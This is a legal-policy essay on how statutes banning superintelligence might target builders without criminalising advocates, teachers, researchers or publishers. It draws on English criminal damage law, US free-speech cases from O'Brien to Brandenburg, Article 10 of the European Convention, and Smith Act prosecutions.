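# Drafting laws against dangerous AI capabilities without restricting ideas, research or publication

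## How a criminal statute separates acts from ideas

In 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Such a ban raises a drafting problem much older than AI. People build AI systems largely from material that they also write, teach and publish, including research papers, computer code and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work). A law against the finished system may therefore apply to people who only study the subject or argue about it. A law drafted to spare all of them may apply too late to stop anyone from building the system.

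Twentieth-century legislatures faced the same problem when they tried to suppress revolutionary movements. At one time or another they outlawed bombings, party membership, lessons in bomb-making and pamphlets that justified bombing. Courts upheld some of these laws and struck down others. Understanding why requires knowing the parts of an offence and the tests courts apply when an offence involves speech.

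### The parts of an offence

The English law on broken windows is a good example. Under section 1(1) of the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, which covers England and Wales, a person commits an offence if he "without lawful excuse destroys or damages any property belonging to another" and intends the damage or is reckless about it.

The conduct element is the act, omission or result that the prosecution must prove, apart from the accused's state of mind. When someone breaks a window by throwing a stone, the conduct element of criminal damage includes both the throw and the broken window. If the stone misses, there is no criminal damage, though there may be an attempt. Other offences, such as drunk driving, require no result, so a driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime.

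The Act also requires certain circumstances. The window must belong to someone else, and it must be "property", which the Act defines as tangible things, with exceptions such as wild mushrooms. Altering a computer's contents counts as damaging the computer only if it impairs the machine's physical condition. Someone who wipes a disk but leaves it in working order has therefore not committed criminal damage, though he may have committed another offence. A drafter who wants a law to cover software has to include it explicitly.

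The mental element is the state of mind that the offence requires. For criminal damage, this is either intention or recklessness. Recklessness means going ahead despite a substantial risk; some statutes also require that the accused was aware of the risk, but the 1971 Act does not define the term. The Act also provides exemptions. For example, a neighbour who breaks down a door to stop a flood has a lawful excuse if he honestly believed, even without justification, that the owner would have consented, or that the property needed immediate protection and his means were reasonable. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, or life for arson and for damage by which the offender meant to endanger life or was reckless about doing so. The offence is still broad, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Criminal Damage*, includes both destructive fires and minor incidents with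 minimal replacement costs.

The Act also covers conduct before any damage occurs. Section 2 punishes threats to damage property, and section 3 punishes anyone who has a thing under his control, even an ordinary hammer, and intends to use it, or to let another person use it, to damage property. Recklessness is not enough for either offence, and the accused must have had the forbidden purpose. The earlier an offence applies, the more Parliament relied on intention to distinguish a vandal from a carpenter. AI bills that restrict a precursor (a resource, capability or research aim that may lead to superintelligence) also apply well before the harm, and their drafters have to decide whether to require a similar purpose.

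### The American tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. A court hearing a First Amendment challenge first decides whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message, while a content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise at night, applies regardless of what is said. Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, and viewpoint-based laws, which favour one opinion over another on the same subject, are even less likely to survive. The general rule does not cover a few long-established categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and incitement. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), incitement has meant speech intended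 and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

A law described as regulating conduct can still be treated as a restriction on speech. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to attempt to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talked with her clients and used no drugs or physical methods, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado answered that it was regulating a treatment, and two lower courts agreed. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that even a law that mostly governs conduct restricts speech when the state applies it to words alone. They cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the government had threatened to use a statute against "material support" for terrorists to prosecute people who gave banned organisations training and expert advice.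 The Court treated that as a restriction on the content of speech too, but the government still won, so a law can survive strict scrutiny.

The majority left two ways for a law to burden speech without facing strict scrutiny for doing so. The state may restrict speech that is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, applies to a protester burning a flag as well as to a gardener burning leaves. Colorado could use neither, because Chiles's clients wanted to do something lawful and her speech was therefore not related to any unlawful conduct. Similarly, if building superintelligence is a crime, a prosecutor can at least argue that a piece of technical advice was part of that crime, but that argument is unavailable while building it remains lawful.

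Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, thought the law mainly regulated medical treatment and burdened speech only incidentally. The majority replied that teaching and protesting are activities too, so the same reasoning would let a state silence either. That reply is strong, but it does not settle every case. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would have raised a harder question, because the U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny where there is no real prospect that officials are suppressing ideas. A ban on arguing for superintelligence would discriminate by viewpoint, while a ban on all detailed instructions for building it, whatever the instructor thinks of the project, would raise the harder question Kagan described.

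The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) is the leading authority on conduct that is also expressive. On 31 March 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft registration certificate before a crowd on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse to persuade others to oppose the Vietnam War. Congress had amended the draft law the year before to punish anyone who knowingly destroyed or mutilated such a certificate. The Court upheld his conviction and set out a four-part test. The regulation must be within the government's constitutional power and further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression, and the incidental restriction on speech must be no greater than the interest requires.

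The third part matters most for separating acts from ideas. The justices found that the certificates proved registration, carried the number a draft board needed to find a file, and reminded the holder to report a change of address. A burned card did none of these things, whether the owner burned it in public or in private. The Court therefore held that O'Brien was punished for the "noncommunicative impact" of his act. It contrasted his case with *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the supposed harm came from the message, because the state had punished people for displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government.

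O'Brien also argued that Congress's real aim was to silence protesters, and he had some evidence. A Senate committee had complained of "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy", and a regulation already required registrants to carry their cards, which led the appeals court to conclude that the amendment could only be about public protest. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute because of legislators' motives, and observed that Congress could pass the same words again after a wiser speech. This leaves a legislature that dislikes a message a fair amount of room to restrict it through a neutrally worded law. Justice John Marshall Harlan, concurring, wrote that the test should not dispose of the rare case where an "incidental" restriction entirely prevents a speaker from reaching a significant audience and he has no other lawful way to reach it.

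Three further doctrines concern how a law restricts speech. One is overbreadth, the defect of a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may properly forbid. Suppose a statute made it a crime to "promote the development of superintelligence". It would cover both a financier who funds a secret data centre and a newspaper columnist who argues for building superintelligence. The financier could challenge the statute because it restricts the columnist's speech, even though he could properly have been convicted under a better statute. If he succeeds, the court may refuse to enforce the provision against anyone. American courts allow this because the columnist may well stay silent rather than risk prosecution to challenge the law himself. Chiles asked for much less, seeking protection only for her talk therapy and not challenging the rest of Colorado's law, including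 its application to physical techniques.

A law is void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it forbids. Vague laws are often overbroad too, but the two defects are distinct. A ban on publishing anything about machine learning, for example, would be clear but far too broad. A ban on "research that could contribute to superintelligence" would be vague, because nobody can say in advance which results will contribute, and police and prosecutors would end up deciding what it covers.

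Prior restraint is an order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. In 1979, for example, the US government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Judges distrust prior restraint more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government has suppressed. A statute that required a licence to publish a training method would clearly be a prior restraint, whereas a licence to run a very large training computation looks more like a permit for a chemical plant.

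### Article 10 of the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the United Kingdom and most of Europe, protects freedom of expression in Article 10. The first paragraph grants the right to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. The second allows restrictions if they meet three conditions. The restriction must be prescribed by law, so that people can find the rule and foresee how it will apply. It must pursue one of the aims in a fixed list, which includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health. And it must be necessary in a democratic society, which requires proportionality. Judges weigh the interference against the aim and consider how severe the penalty is. The European Court of Human Rights adds in its *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025) that the exceptions must be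 interpreted strictly and that the state must establish the need for them convincingly.

A ban on dangerous AI would have little trouble meeting the European Convention on Human Rights' list of legitimate aims. The dispute would be over whether the ban was necessary. European judges weigh the particular restriction against the particular danger, without the fixed levels of scrutiny used in American law. This makes the result harder to predict but gives a carefully limited law a better chance. In both systems, the label a state gives to conduct does not settle whether it counts as expression. The European Court of Human Rights does not consider itself bound by a domestic court's description of what an applicant did, and it has treated hanging dirty laundry on the railings of the Hungarian parliament as expression. It does distinguish acts of that kind from crimes that have no connection with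 expression.

The Strasbourg court also recognises that a very broad law can interfere with expression before any prosecution if it leads potential authors to censor themselves, but general unease about a law is not enough to bring a complaint. In *Akdeniz and Others v. Turkey* (2021), which concerned a temporary ban on reporting parts of a parliamentary inquiry, the court allowed a television journalist to complain because the ban stopped her from doing her work, but not two academics, who had not claimed that the ban prevented them from publishing comments or research. An AI researcher who objected to a new statute would have to show that it directly affected her own work.

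### Six people

Six invented people will serve as test cases for the laws that follow.

1. The advocate argues in print that superintelligence should be built.
2. The member joins and funds a group with that aim.
3. The teacher explains how to build it.
4. The researcher publishes a more efficient training method.
5. The releaser posts model weights for anyone to download.
6. The builder trains the system.

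Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal to the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), uses the verbs "develop or deploy". A statute that forbids anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence clearly covers someone who builds it, and the government's reason for stopping him has nothing to do with his opinions. The statute clearly doesn't cover someone who only advocates building it, and one that covered her merely for her argument would be viewpoint-based.

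A drafter could describe what each of the other four does without mentioning an idea: one provides funds, one delivers training, one makes a method available and one distributes a file. Each may also help the builder a great deal. The member's subscription pays for computers, but it also pays for pamphlets, and joining a group is one of the ordinary ways people hold an opinion together. The teacher is harder to fit under *O'Brien*. Burning a draft card destroys it whether or not anyone is watching, but a lesson is dangerous only because somebody understands it, so the government's interest is tied to the communication itself. The government's better argument is that the lesson was part of a crime. That is plausible if the teacher is on the phone with the builder, correcting his code, and much less so if she is lecturing to three hundred students.

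Whether a researcher is criminally liable for publishing a cheaper training method depends almost entirely on the mental element of the offence. Suppose her method would cut the cost of training a model that reads hospital scans, and also the cost of training a superintelligence. She does not intend the second use, but she may well know there is a risk of it. An offence that requires intention would not cover her. If recklessness is enough, her freedom to publish depends on how large a risk a jury thinks she took and on whether the statute exempts research.

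Releasing a model file is closer to burning a draft card than teaching is, because the file will run on a machine whether or not anyone understands it. But scientists download the same file to study the model, and a rule that keeps it from someone building a dangerous system also keeps it from those scientists.

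## Offences of advocacy: from treason to incitement

A modern American drafter would hardly think of prosecuting an advocate who only argues in print that people should build superintelligence, but for centuries legislatures on both sides of the Atlantic punished people for advocacy alone. Their laws usually described the offence as plotting, sedition or advocacy with an evil purpose, rather than as expressing an opinion, and left judges to decide how close the words had to come to an act.

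### Treason and the overt act

The *Treason Act 1351*, parts of which are still in force in England, made it treason to "compass or imagine the Death of our Lord the King". Both verbs meant plotting, so the crime was complete before any attack took place. The Act also covered levying war against the king and giving his enemies "Aid and Comfort". It required proof by "open Deed", but according to The National Archives this applied only to helping the king's enemies, so the text did not require a deed for imagining the king's death.

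Within about fifty years judges were using the gap. In 1402 the King's Bench tried John Sperhauk for repeating a claim by a tailor's wife in Baldock that Henry IV was a butcher's bastard and that the Earl of March should be king. The justices consulted the king's council, found that Sperhauk had meant to turn people against the king, and condemned him to hanging, drawing and quartering. Judges were less sure in 1444 about Thomas Kerver, a Reading gentleman who had told an abbot's servants that the kingdom would be £100,000 better off if Henry VI had died twenty years earlier. A jury convicted Kerver of imagining the king's death but acquitted him of encouraging others to do so. The chief justice doubted that this was enough for high treason, so he ordered a new investigation, and a second jury convicted Kerver on redrafted charges. The king pardoned him but ordered that he not be told until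 the hanging had begun.

The American revolutionaries did much the same to their opponents. In 1781 New York made it a felony to maintain that the King of Great Britain had any authority over the state. But the framers of the US Constitution had seen both sides threaten their neighbours with treason charges, and in 1787 they wrote a narrow definition of treason into the document so that Congress could not widen it. Treason consists "only in levying War" against the United States or in "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court. The framers left out the English offence of compassing the king's death. Justia's *Treason*, a commentary on the clause, traces most of the English law of "constructive treason" (treason that judges inferred from words and lesser acts) to that phrase.

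The Supreme Court's *Cramer v. United States* (1945) shows how demanding the rule is. Anthony Cramer, a German-born boiler-room worker in New York, met two Nazi saboteurs in June 1942, one of them an old friend. Witnesses saw the men drinking and talking earnestly in public places, but no two witnesses could testify to what they said. The Court reversed Cramer's conviction because an overt act must be enough, in its setting, to show that the accused actually gave the enemy aid and comfort, and meeting the saboteurs for drinks did not show that. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion treats the act and the disloyal purpose as separate requirements, so a citizen does not commit treason if he sympathises with the enemy but does nothing to help it, or if his speech against the government helps the enemy but he did not mean to betray his country.

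The treason clause does not stop Congress from creating other crimes of subversion, provided it is not merely evading the clause. Opponents of the new Constitution feared that Congress would punish political speech under another name, such as sedition. Congress did so less than ten years after the first presidential inauguration.

### The Sedition Act of 1798

War with France seemed likely in 1798, and the Republican opposition sympathised with the French. The Federalists, the party of President John Adams, responded with the Sedition Act. Section 1 forbade people to conspire against federal measures, or to "counsel, advise, or attempt to procure" a riot or insurrection, whether or not one followed. Section 2, as reproduced in Teaching American History's *Sedition Act*, applied to anyone who should "write, print, utter, or publish" false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government,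 either house of Congress or the President. The writer had to intend to defame them, bring them "into contempt or disrepute", or achieve another listed purpose, such as stirring up sedition. The maximum penalty under Section 2 was two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The section did not protect the Vice President, Thomas Jefferson, who was a Republican.

The Sedition Act had safeguards that a careful drafter might still choose. The prosecution had to prove intent and falsity, the accused could defend himself by proving that what he wrote was true, and the jury decided the law as well as the facts. Ragsdale (2005), in *The Sedition Act Trials*, shows how little these safeguards helped. Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont, had accused the Adams administration of "an unbounded thirst for ridiculous pomp". To prove this at trial, he asked the presiding judge, Justice William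 Paterson, whether he had noticed any pomp when he dined with the President. Paterson said he had not. He then told the jury to decide only whether the language could be anything other than seditious, which reduced the question of intent to a question about the text. The jury convicted Lyon within an hour. He served four months, and Vermont re-elected him while he was in jail.

A truth defence protects someone who reports facts but does little for someone who passes judgement on a government, because no witness can prove an opinion, such as that a president is vain. At the trial of the pamphleteer James Callender, Justice Samuel Chase set a nearly impossible standard for proving truth and refused to hear the main defence witness.

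Ragsdale counts at least 26 people prosecuted for publications or public remarks, all of them opponents of Adams. The historian Wendell Bird, cited by the American free-speech group FIRE, found 51 prosecutions and 126 defendants, where earlier historians had generally accepted 14 indictments. Much of the increase comes from section 1 of the Sedition Act, under which prosecutors charged 83 people over the Fries Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. The Act expired on 3 March 1801, the day before Jefferson became President, and he pardoned those convicted under it. The U.S. Supreme Court never ruled on whether the Act was constitutional.

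### Criminal anarchy and criminal syndicalism

A century later, American legislatures moved from punishing insults to punishing doctrines. In September 1901 Leon Czolgosz, an anarchist, shot President William McKinley in Buffalo, and New York State passed a law against criminal anarchy the following year. The law defined criminal anarchy as the "doctrine" that people should overthrow organised government by force, by assassinating officials or by any other unlawful means. It made it a felony to advocate, advise or teach "the duty, necessity or propriety" of doing so, or to publish material that did. Murder and conspiracy to murder were already crimes, but the new law also covered people who had joined no plot.

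In 1919 the socialist newspaper *The Revolutionary Age* printed a "Left Wing Manifesto" calling for mass strikes to bring down the parliamentary state. New York prosecuted the paper's business manager, Benjamin Gitlow, and proved that he had arranged the manifesto's printing and distribution, but offered no evidence that anyone had acted on it. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two. The majority read the state's statute as not covering abstract advocacy, which means arguing that something is right or necessary without urging anyone to do it. But it classed the manifesto as "the language of direct incitement", and held that New York did not have to show that this document was likely to cause harm, because the legislature had already judged such speech dangerous. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied in dissent that "every idea is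 an incitement" and that the manifesto had no chance of starting an uprising.

Meanwhile, a second group of statutes spread through the western and midwestern states. Idaho passed the first criminal syndicalism law in 1917, and about twenty states had one by 1920. Syndicalists wanted workers to take control of industry through strikes and direct action, and the laws mainly targeted the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union strong among miners, loggers and farm labourers. California's 1919 statute defined criminal syndicalism as any doctrine "advocating, teaching or aiding and abetting" crime, sabotage or violence to change industrial ownership or bring about political change. It punished people who taught the doctrine, published it, justified it in certain ways, or organised or knowingly joined a group that existed to promote it.

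In 1919 Charlotte Anita Whitney attended the Oakland convention that founded the California branch of the Communist Labor Party. She backed a resolution to seek power through elections, but the delegates rejected it and adopted a more radical programme. Whitney remained a member. The prosecution did not have to show that she had urged violence herself, because she was charged with helping to organise the party and joining it. In *Whitney v. California* (1927) every justice voted to uphold her conviction. Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Holmes, did so only because she had not argued at trial that there was no serious and immediate danger, and in the rest of his opinion he argued against the majority's approach. The governors of New York and California later pardoned Gitlow and Whitney respectively.

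### The Smith Act

Congress modelled the Smith Act of 1940 on New York's law. The Supreme Court's *Yates v. United States* (1957) reproduces both the original text and the version re-enacted in 1948. The main clause of the 1948 version applies to anyone who knowingly or wilfully "advocates, abets, advises, or teaches the duty, necessity, desirability, or propriety" of overthrowing any government in the United States by force or violence.

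The verbs cover the public speaker, the person who encourages or helps him, the private counsellor and the instructor. The four nouns matter more. A person teaches the duty of revolution by arguing that people must revolt, its necessity by arguing that nothing else will work, its desirability by arguing only that revolt would be good, and its propriety by arguing only that it would be permissible. On a dictionary reading, a philosophy lecturer who concluded that violent revolution is sometimes justified would have taught its propriety. New York's 1902 wording did not include "abets" or "desirability", so the federal text was slightly broader than its model.

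The publishing clause covers people who print, edit, sell or publicly display such material, but only if they intend to cause the overthrow of the government. That condition protects librarians and ordinary booksellers. Another clause applies to anyone who organises a group that teaches or encourages violent overthrow, and it also contains the Act's membership offence. The 1940 Act separately punished attempts and conspiracies to do any of these things. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

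Prosecutors mostly charged conspiracy. A conspiracy to advocate is several steps from any violence, because the defendants have only agreed to speak, their speech may not persuade anyone, and anyone it does persuade may not act.

### *Dennis* and the case for acting early

In 1948 a federal grand jury indicted twelve national leaders of the Communist Party, including its general secretary, Eugene Dennis, for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government and to organise the party for that purpose. Eleven stood trial, and the twelfth was excused because of illness. The judge, Harold Medina, had argued Cramer's successful appeal as a lawyer. The prosecution proved that the defendants had re-established the party in 1945 and taught Marxist-Leninist texts in its schools, but did not charge them with attempting a revolution. The jury convicted all eleven, and the U.S. Supreme Court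 upheld the convictions six to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

Chief Justice Fred Vinson gave the fullest argument for punishing advocacy early. He argued that if a government knows a disciplined group is training its members to strike when the moment comes, it need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". By then it may be too late, and even a failed uprising does great damage. Vinson adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand of the appeals court, under which a judge asks whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech.

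Hand's formula in effect multiplies the gravity of a harm by its probability. If a revolution would be a hundred times worse than a riot, the state may restrict speech urging revolution at one hundredth of the probability of harm it would need to restrict speech urging a riot. The formula sets no minimum probability, so the worse the feared event, the more speech the state may punish on slight evidence. Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe the technology could kill everyone. If judges accepted that premise and applied the formula, they might convict someone for an essay in favour of building superintelligence, even if the essay had only a very small chance of leading anybody to build it.

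Brandeis had answered this kind of argument in *Whitney*, 24 years earlier. He thought a state could restrict speech only to prevent a serious harm so imminent that it might occur before people could discuss it properly. If there is time for discussion, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". He also required the harm to be in proportion to the restriction. In his example, a state may punish people who walk across someone's unfenced land or conspire to do so, but it may not make it a felony to join a society which teaches that walkers have a moral right to cross, even if some members are about to do it.

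Brandeis's argument depends on discussion having a chance to work. Vinson thought it had none against a secret organisation whose members had already made up their minds, and Jackson, concurring in *Dennis*, wanted to require immediate danger only in cases like a hot-headed speech on a street corner. This is the better part of the *Dennis* reasoning, but it supports a narrower law than the one the Court upheld. If the danger comes from secret preparation, the state can punish the preparation, including an agreement to carry out an attack, without criminalising advocacy. Justice William O. Douglas objected in dissent that the prosecution's case rested on the teaching of four books, including *The Communist Manifesto*, that anyone could lawfully own. He argued that if the books were lawful but teaching them with a bad purpose was not, guilt depended on who the teacher was.

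### What *Yates* required

The Justice Department next prosecuted less senior Communists. In 1951 it charged fourteen party leaders in California, including Oleta Yates, with conspiring to advocate and teach the violent overthrow of the government and to organise the party. A jury convicted all of them, and the judge sentenced each to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Both sides had asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the defendants had advocated action, in language calculated to incite people to it. He refused because he thought *Dennis* had made that instruction unnecessary. In his view, anyone who advocated forcible overthrow intending to bring it about was guilty, "whether it is language of incitement or not". He conceded to the lawyers that the language in evidence was that of "philosophy and theory and academic treatment".

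Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority of the Supreme Court, held that the Smith Act did not cover someone who preached violent revolution in the abstract, even in the hope that it would happen one day. The speaker had to urge listeners to do something, immediately or in the future, "rather than merely to believe in something". Harlan explained *Dennis* as a case about a group preparing its members for violence at a later date. He admitted that the distinction between urging action and urging belief was subtle, and said jurors therefore needed clear instructions about it.

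The majority then reviewed some 14,000 typed pages of record. It found hundreds of occasions on which party members discussed overthrow as theory, and about half a dozen that might count as the party advocating action, most of them unconnected with any defendant or many years too old. The only evidence against five of the fourteen defendants was long service in the party. Two of the five edited its West Coast newspaper, in which the prosecution had found nothing useful. The justices ordered acquittals for all five but allowed the government to retry the other nine, because witnesses had linked some to classes in San Francisco that might have prepared students for sabotage and street fighting, and the rest to an "underground" group in Los Angeles that trained trusted members for a crisis. The government eventually dropped the charges against those nine.

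A conspiracy charge also required an overt act, but this gave the defendants much less protection than the treason clause had given Cramer. The prosecution had proved two such acts, both public meetings where speakers praised Soviet leaders and criticised American foreign policy. The government conceded that nobody had said or done anything unlawful at either. The majority accepted that a lawful meeting could serve as an overt act, since the act only had to show that the conspiracy was under way. Justice Hugo Black, joined by Douglas, thought the law should be as strict here as in a treason trial. He would have acquitted all fourteen, and complained that the Act let juries convict people "for agreeing to talk, as distinguished from agreeing to act". A modern bill that added an overt-act requirement to an offence of advocacy would protect very little speech if any public meeting could count.

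Harlan based this on the meaning of the statute and left the First Amendment question undecided. The majority in *Gitlow* had already read almost identical words in New York's law as excluding abstract doctrine, and Congress knew of that decision when it copied the law. Representative John McCormack, a leading supporter, had also told a committee hearing in 1935 that advocacy meant advocacy "in a manner to incite". Harlan would not assume that Congress had ignored a "constitutional danger zone so clearly marked". The justices thus narrowed the Act without overruling *Dennis* or setting a constitutional limit on Congress, which could still respond by changing the wording.

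In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the government argued that "organize" in the Smith Act included everything that keeps a party going, from recruiting members to forming new branches. The defendants said that it meant founding the party, which had happened by 1945, so the three-year time limit had expired before the 1951 indictment. Dictionaries supported both readings. The majority chose the narrow one because judges interpret criminal statutes strictly, and threw out that part of the case. In 1962 Congress left the Act's advocacy clause unchanged but defined organising to include recruiting new members, forming new units, and regrouping or expanding existing ones. This was almost exactly the definition that the trial judge had given the *Yates* jury.

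By then the amendment had hardly any prosecutions left to help. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Yates v. United States (1957)* counts 15 new cases against 129 Communists after *Dennis*, with 96 convictions and 10 acquittals, and only one further conviction after 1957. The twelve leaders indicted in 1948 bring the number of Communist Party defendants to 141. There were also two wartime cases. The first, in 1941, was against 29 people linked to the Socialist Workers Party, 18 of whom went to prison. The other, against about 30 alleged fascist sympathisers, ended in a mistrial in 1944 when the judge died. In all, the government used the Smith Act against roughly 200 people, though some published totals are slightly higher.

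### *Brandenburg*

Twelve years later, in a case about the Ku Klux Klan, the Supreme Court stated the constitutional rule that Harlan had avoided stating. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally on a farm. Hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio prosecuted him under its 1919 criminal syndicalism law, relying mainly on the films, and the trial court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

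In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the justices unanimously reversed the conviction, struck down the statute and overruled *Whitney*. Ohio had made it a crime to advocate or teach the "duty, necessity, or propriety" of violence as a means of reform. The conviction was invalid because neither the statute's wording nor the judge's instructions separated such teaching from incitement. The decision introduced the modern test for incitement, with its requirement of imminent lawless action.

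The *Brandenburg* test went further than *Yates*, which had allowed punishment for urging people to act at some later time. The Court applied the stricter rule in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police had arrested Gregory Hess at an anti-war demonstration for shouting that the crowd would take the street "later", and the majority held that this was at most advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time. In *Brandenburg*, the Court did not overrule *Dennis*, because it read the Smith Act as having always required more than advocacy of a doctrine. The Act therefore remains law, although a prosecutor who used its advocacy clause today would have to meet the *Brandenburg* test. That test has no equivalent of Hand's discount, so the state must show that unlawful action was both likely and imminent, however terrible the predicted harm.

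### Encouraging terrorism in the United Kingdom

In Britain, by contrast, Parliament passed the *Terrorism Act 2006* after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005. Section 1 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person is likely to understand as direct or indirect encouragement to members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate acts of terrorism. The publisher must intend to encourage such acts or be reckless about doing so. The prosecution need not show that anyone was encouraged. Parliament raised the maximum sentence from seven years to fifteen in 2019.

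Indirect encouragement includes a statement that "glorifies" terrorism, past or future, if members of the public could reasonably infer that they should emulate it in existing circumstances. Glorification covers any form of praise or celebration. Suppose a man posts a poem praising the London bombers as an example for young men today. He has told nobody to do anything, and an American court would protect him unless violence was imminent and likely. An English jury could convict him even if he did not intend to encourage terrorism, provided he realised that some readers might take the poem as encouragement and posted it anyway.

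The argument for section 1 is that recruiters often praise the dead rather than give orders, and that a reader may take a year to go from admiration to violence. An imminence rule would miss most of this recruitment. The emulation condition is meant to protect the historian who admires a nineteenth-century assassin, and it is fairly close to Harlan's distinction between doing and believing. But it depends on what readers would infer, which an author cannot fully control. The definition of terrorism also covers political violence against foreign governments, including dictatorships, so a writer who praises an armed rising against a tyrant abroad has to rely partly on prosecutors' good sense.

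### The advocate

Suppose that the United States has made it a crime to build superintelligence, and the advocate publishes an essay arguing that the ban is a mistake and that brave engineers should ignore it. Urging people to break the law goes beyond abstract advocacy, so *Yates* alone might not protect her. *Brandenburg* would, because most of her readers have no data centre, and those who do would need months to prepare and carry out a training run. Her position changes if she stands in front of a company's engineers, with the machines ready, and urges them to start the forbidden run that night. Existing law on incitement and solicitation could deal with that speech, so an AI statute needs no advocacy clause.

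A drafter can accidentally expose advocates to prosecution by using verbs such as "promote", "encourage" or "advance". An American court might narrow these verbs, as Justice Harlan narrowed "advocate" and "teach" in *Yates*, but the first defendants could wait years for that ruling. The five people acquitted in *Yates* waited six years after their indictment. It is safer to leave such verbs out or to limit the offence to incitement in the statute's text.

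In England, the *Terrorism Act 2006* would not apply to her essay, because training an AI system is not in itself terrorism. The *Serious Crime Act 2007* might apply, because it makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging a crime, with the intention of encouraging it, whether or not the crime is imminent. If Parliament made building superintelligence a crime, this general offence would apply automatically. It could cover an essay that told engineers to defy the ban, but it would not cover one that called for the ban's repeal. Parliament could protect the first essay too, but it would have to do so expressly.

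Even when an advocate is free to publish, prosecutors can later use her writing as evidence against her. In the seventeenth century the English judge Matthew Hale accepted that a man's words could explain an ambiguous act in a treason trial, and American courts still admit a defendant's statements to prove motive or intent. If the advocate later buys many chips and says they are for weather forecasting, prosecutors could offer her essays as evidence of what she really meant to build. The more an AI law relies on purpose to separate innocent from guilty uses of the same equipment, the more reason people in the field will have to be careful about what they publish.

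## Offences of membership and association

A membership offence makes a prosecutor's job easier because he need only prove that the accused belonged to a group that planned or urged an attack, not that she did so herself. Supporters of such laws say that a disciplined organisation is more dangerous than the same people acting separately, and that a treasurer who collects subscriptions helps a saboteur even if they never meet. But people join groups for many different reasons, and many members know little about what their leaders intend.

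### The Smith Act's membership clause

The Smith Act also covered anyone who became or remained a member of a group that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, "knowing the purposes thereof". As written, the clause required only membership and knowledge, but in *Scales v. United States* (1961) the U.S. Supreme Court read two more requirements into it.

Junius Scales ran the Communist Party in North and South Carolina. He recruited members and promoted the training of promising young recruits at secret party schools. At one school, an instructor demonstrated how to kill a person with a pencil. A jury convicted Scales under the membership clause, the judge sentenced him to six years, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four.

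Justice Harlan, who had written *Yates*, wrote for the majority again. He started from the principle that guilt is personal, so a court may punish someone for his connection with other people's crimes only if the connection is substantial. The prosecution therefore had to prove that the party was urging action and not just teaching doctrine, and that Scales knew this. It also had to prove that he was an active member and that he had specific intent, meaning that he personally intended to overthrow the government by force as soon as circumstances allowed. A member who knew of the party's violent aims but had joined for its work on wages or racial equality might be "foolish, deluded, or perhaps merely optimistic", in Harlan's words, but was not guilty.

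On the same day the Court unanimously reversed the conviction of John Noto, a party official in western New York. The prosecution had presented extensive proof of what the party taught about revolution, but very little of what it was telling its members to do. Harlan held in *Noto v. United States* that there must be substantial evidence of a call to violence, now or in the future, and that it must implicate the party as a whole, not just a faction. He would not fill the gaps with evidence from Scales's trial, so the same national party counted as a criminal organisation in Scales's case but not in Noto's.

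These requirements made the clause much fairer but much less useful, because a prosecutor who can prove that an active member knows of a violent plan and means it to succeed can often charge him with conspiracy instead. Scales still went to prison, even though the government had not proved that he committed or planned any particular act of violence. Justice Douglas dissented, complaining that the Court had legalised guilt by association. Scales had left the party four years before the ruling. President Kennedy commuted his sentence at Christmas 1962, after he had served about fifteen months, and he is still the only person to have served a prison term under the membership clause.

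### The Internal Security Act of 1950

By 1950 many members of Congress thought the Smith Act too narrow, because it applied only to groups that favoured violence. They passed the Internal Security Act over President Truman's veto, aiming mainly to expose Communist organisations. These had to register with the Attorney General and hand over their accounts and the names of their officers. A "Communist-action" organisation, one controlled by the world Communist movement, also had to hand over its membership list. An amendment in 1954 also required a list of printing presses. If an organisation refused to register, the Attorney General could ask a new Subversive Activities Control Board to order it to.

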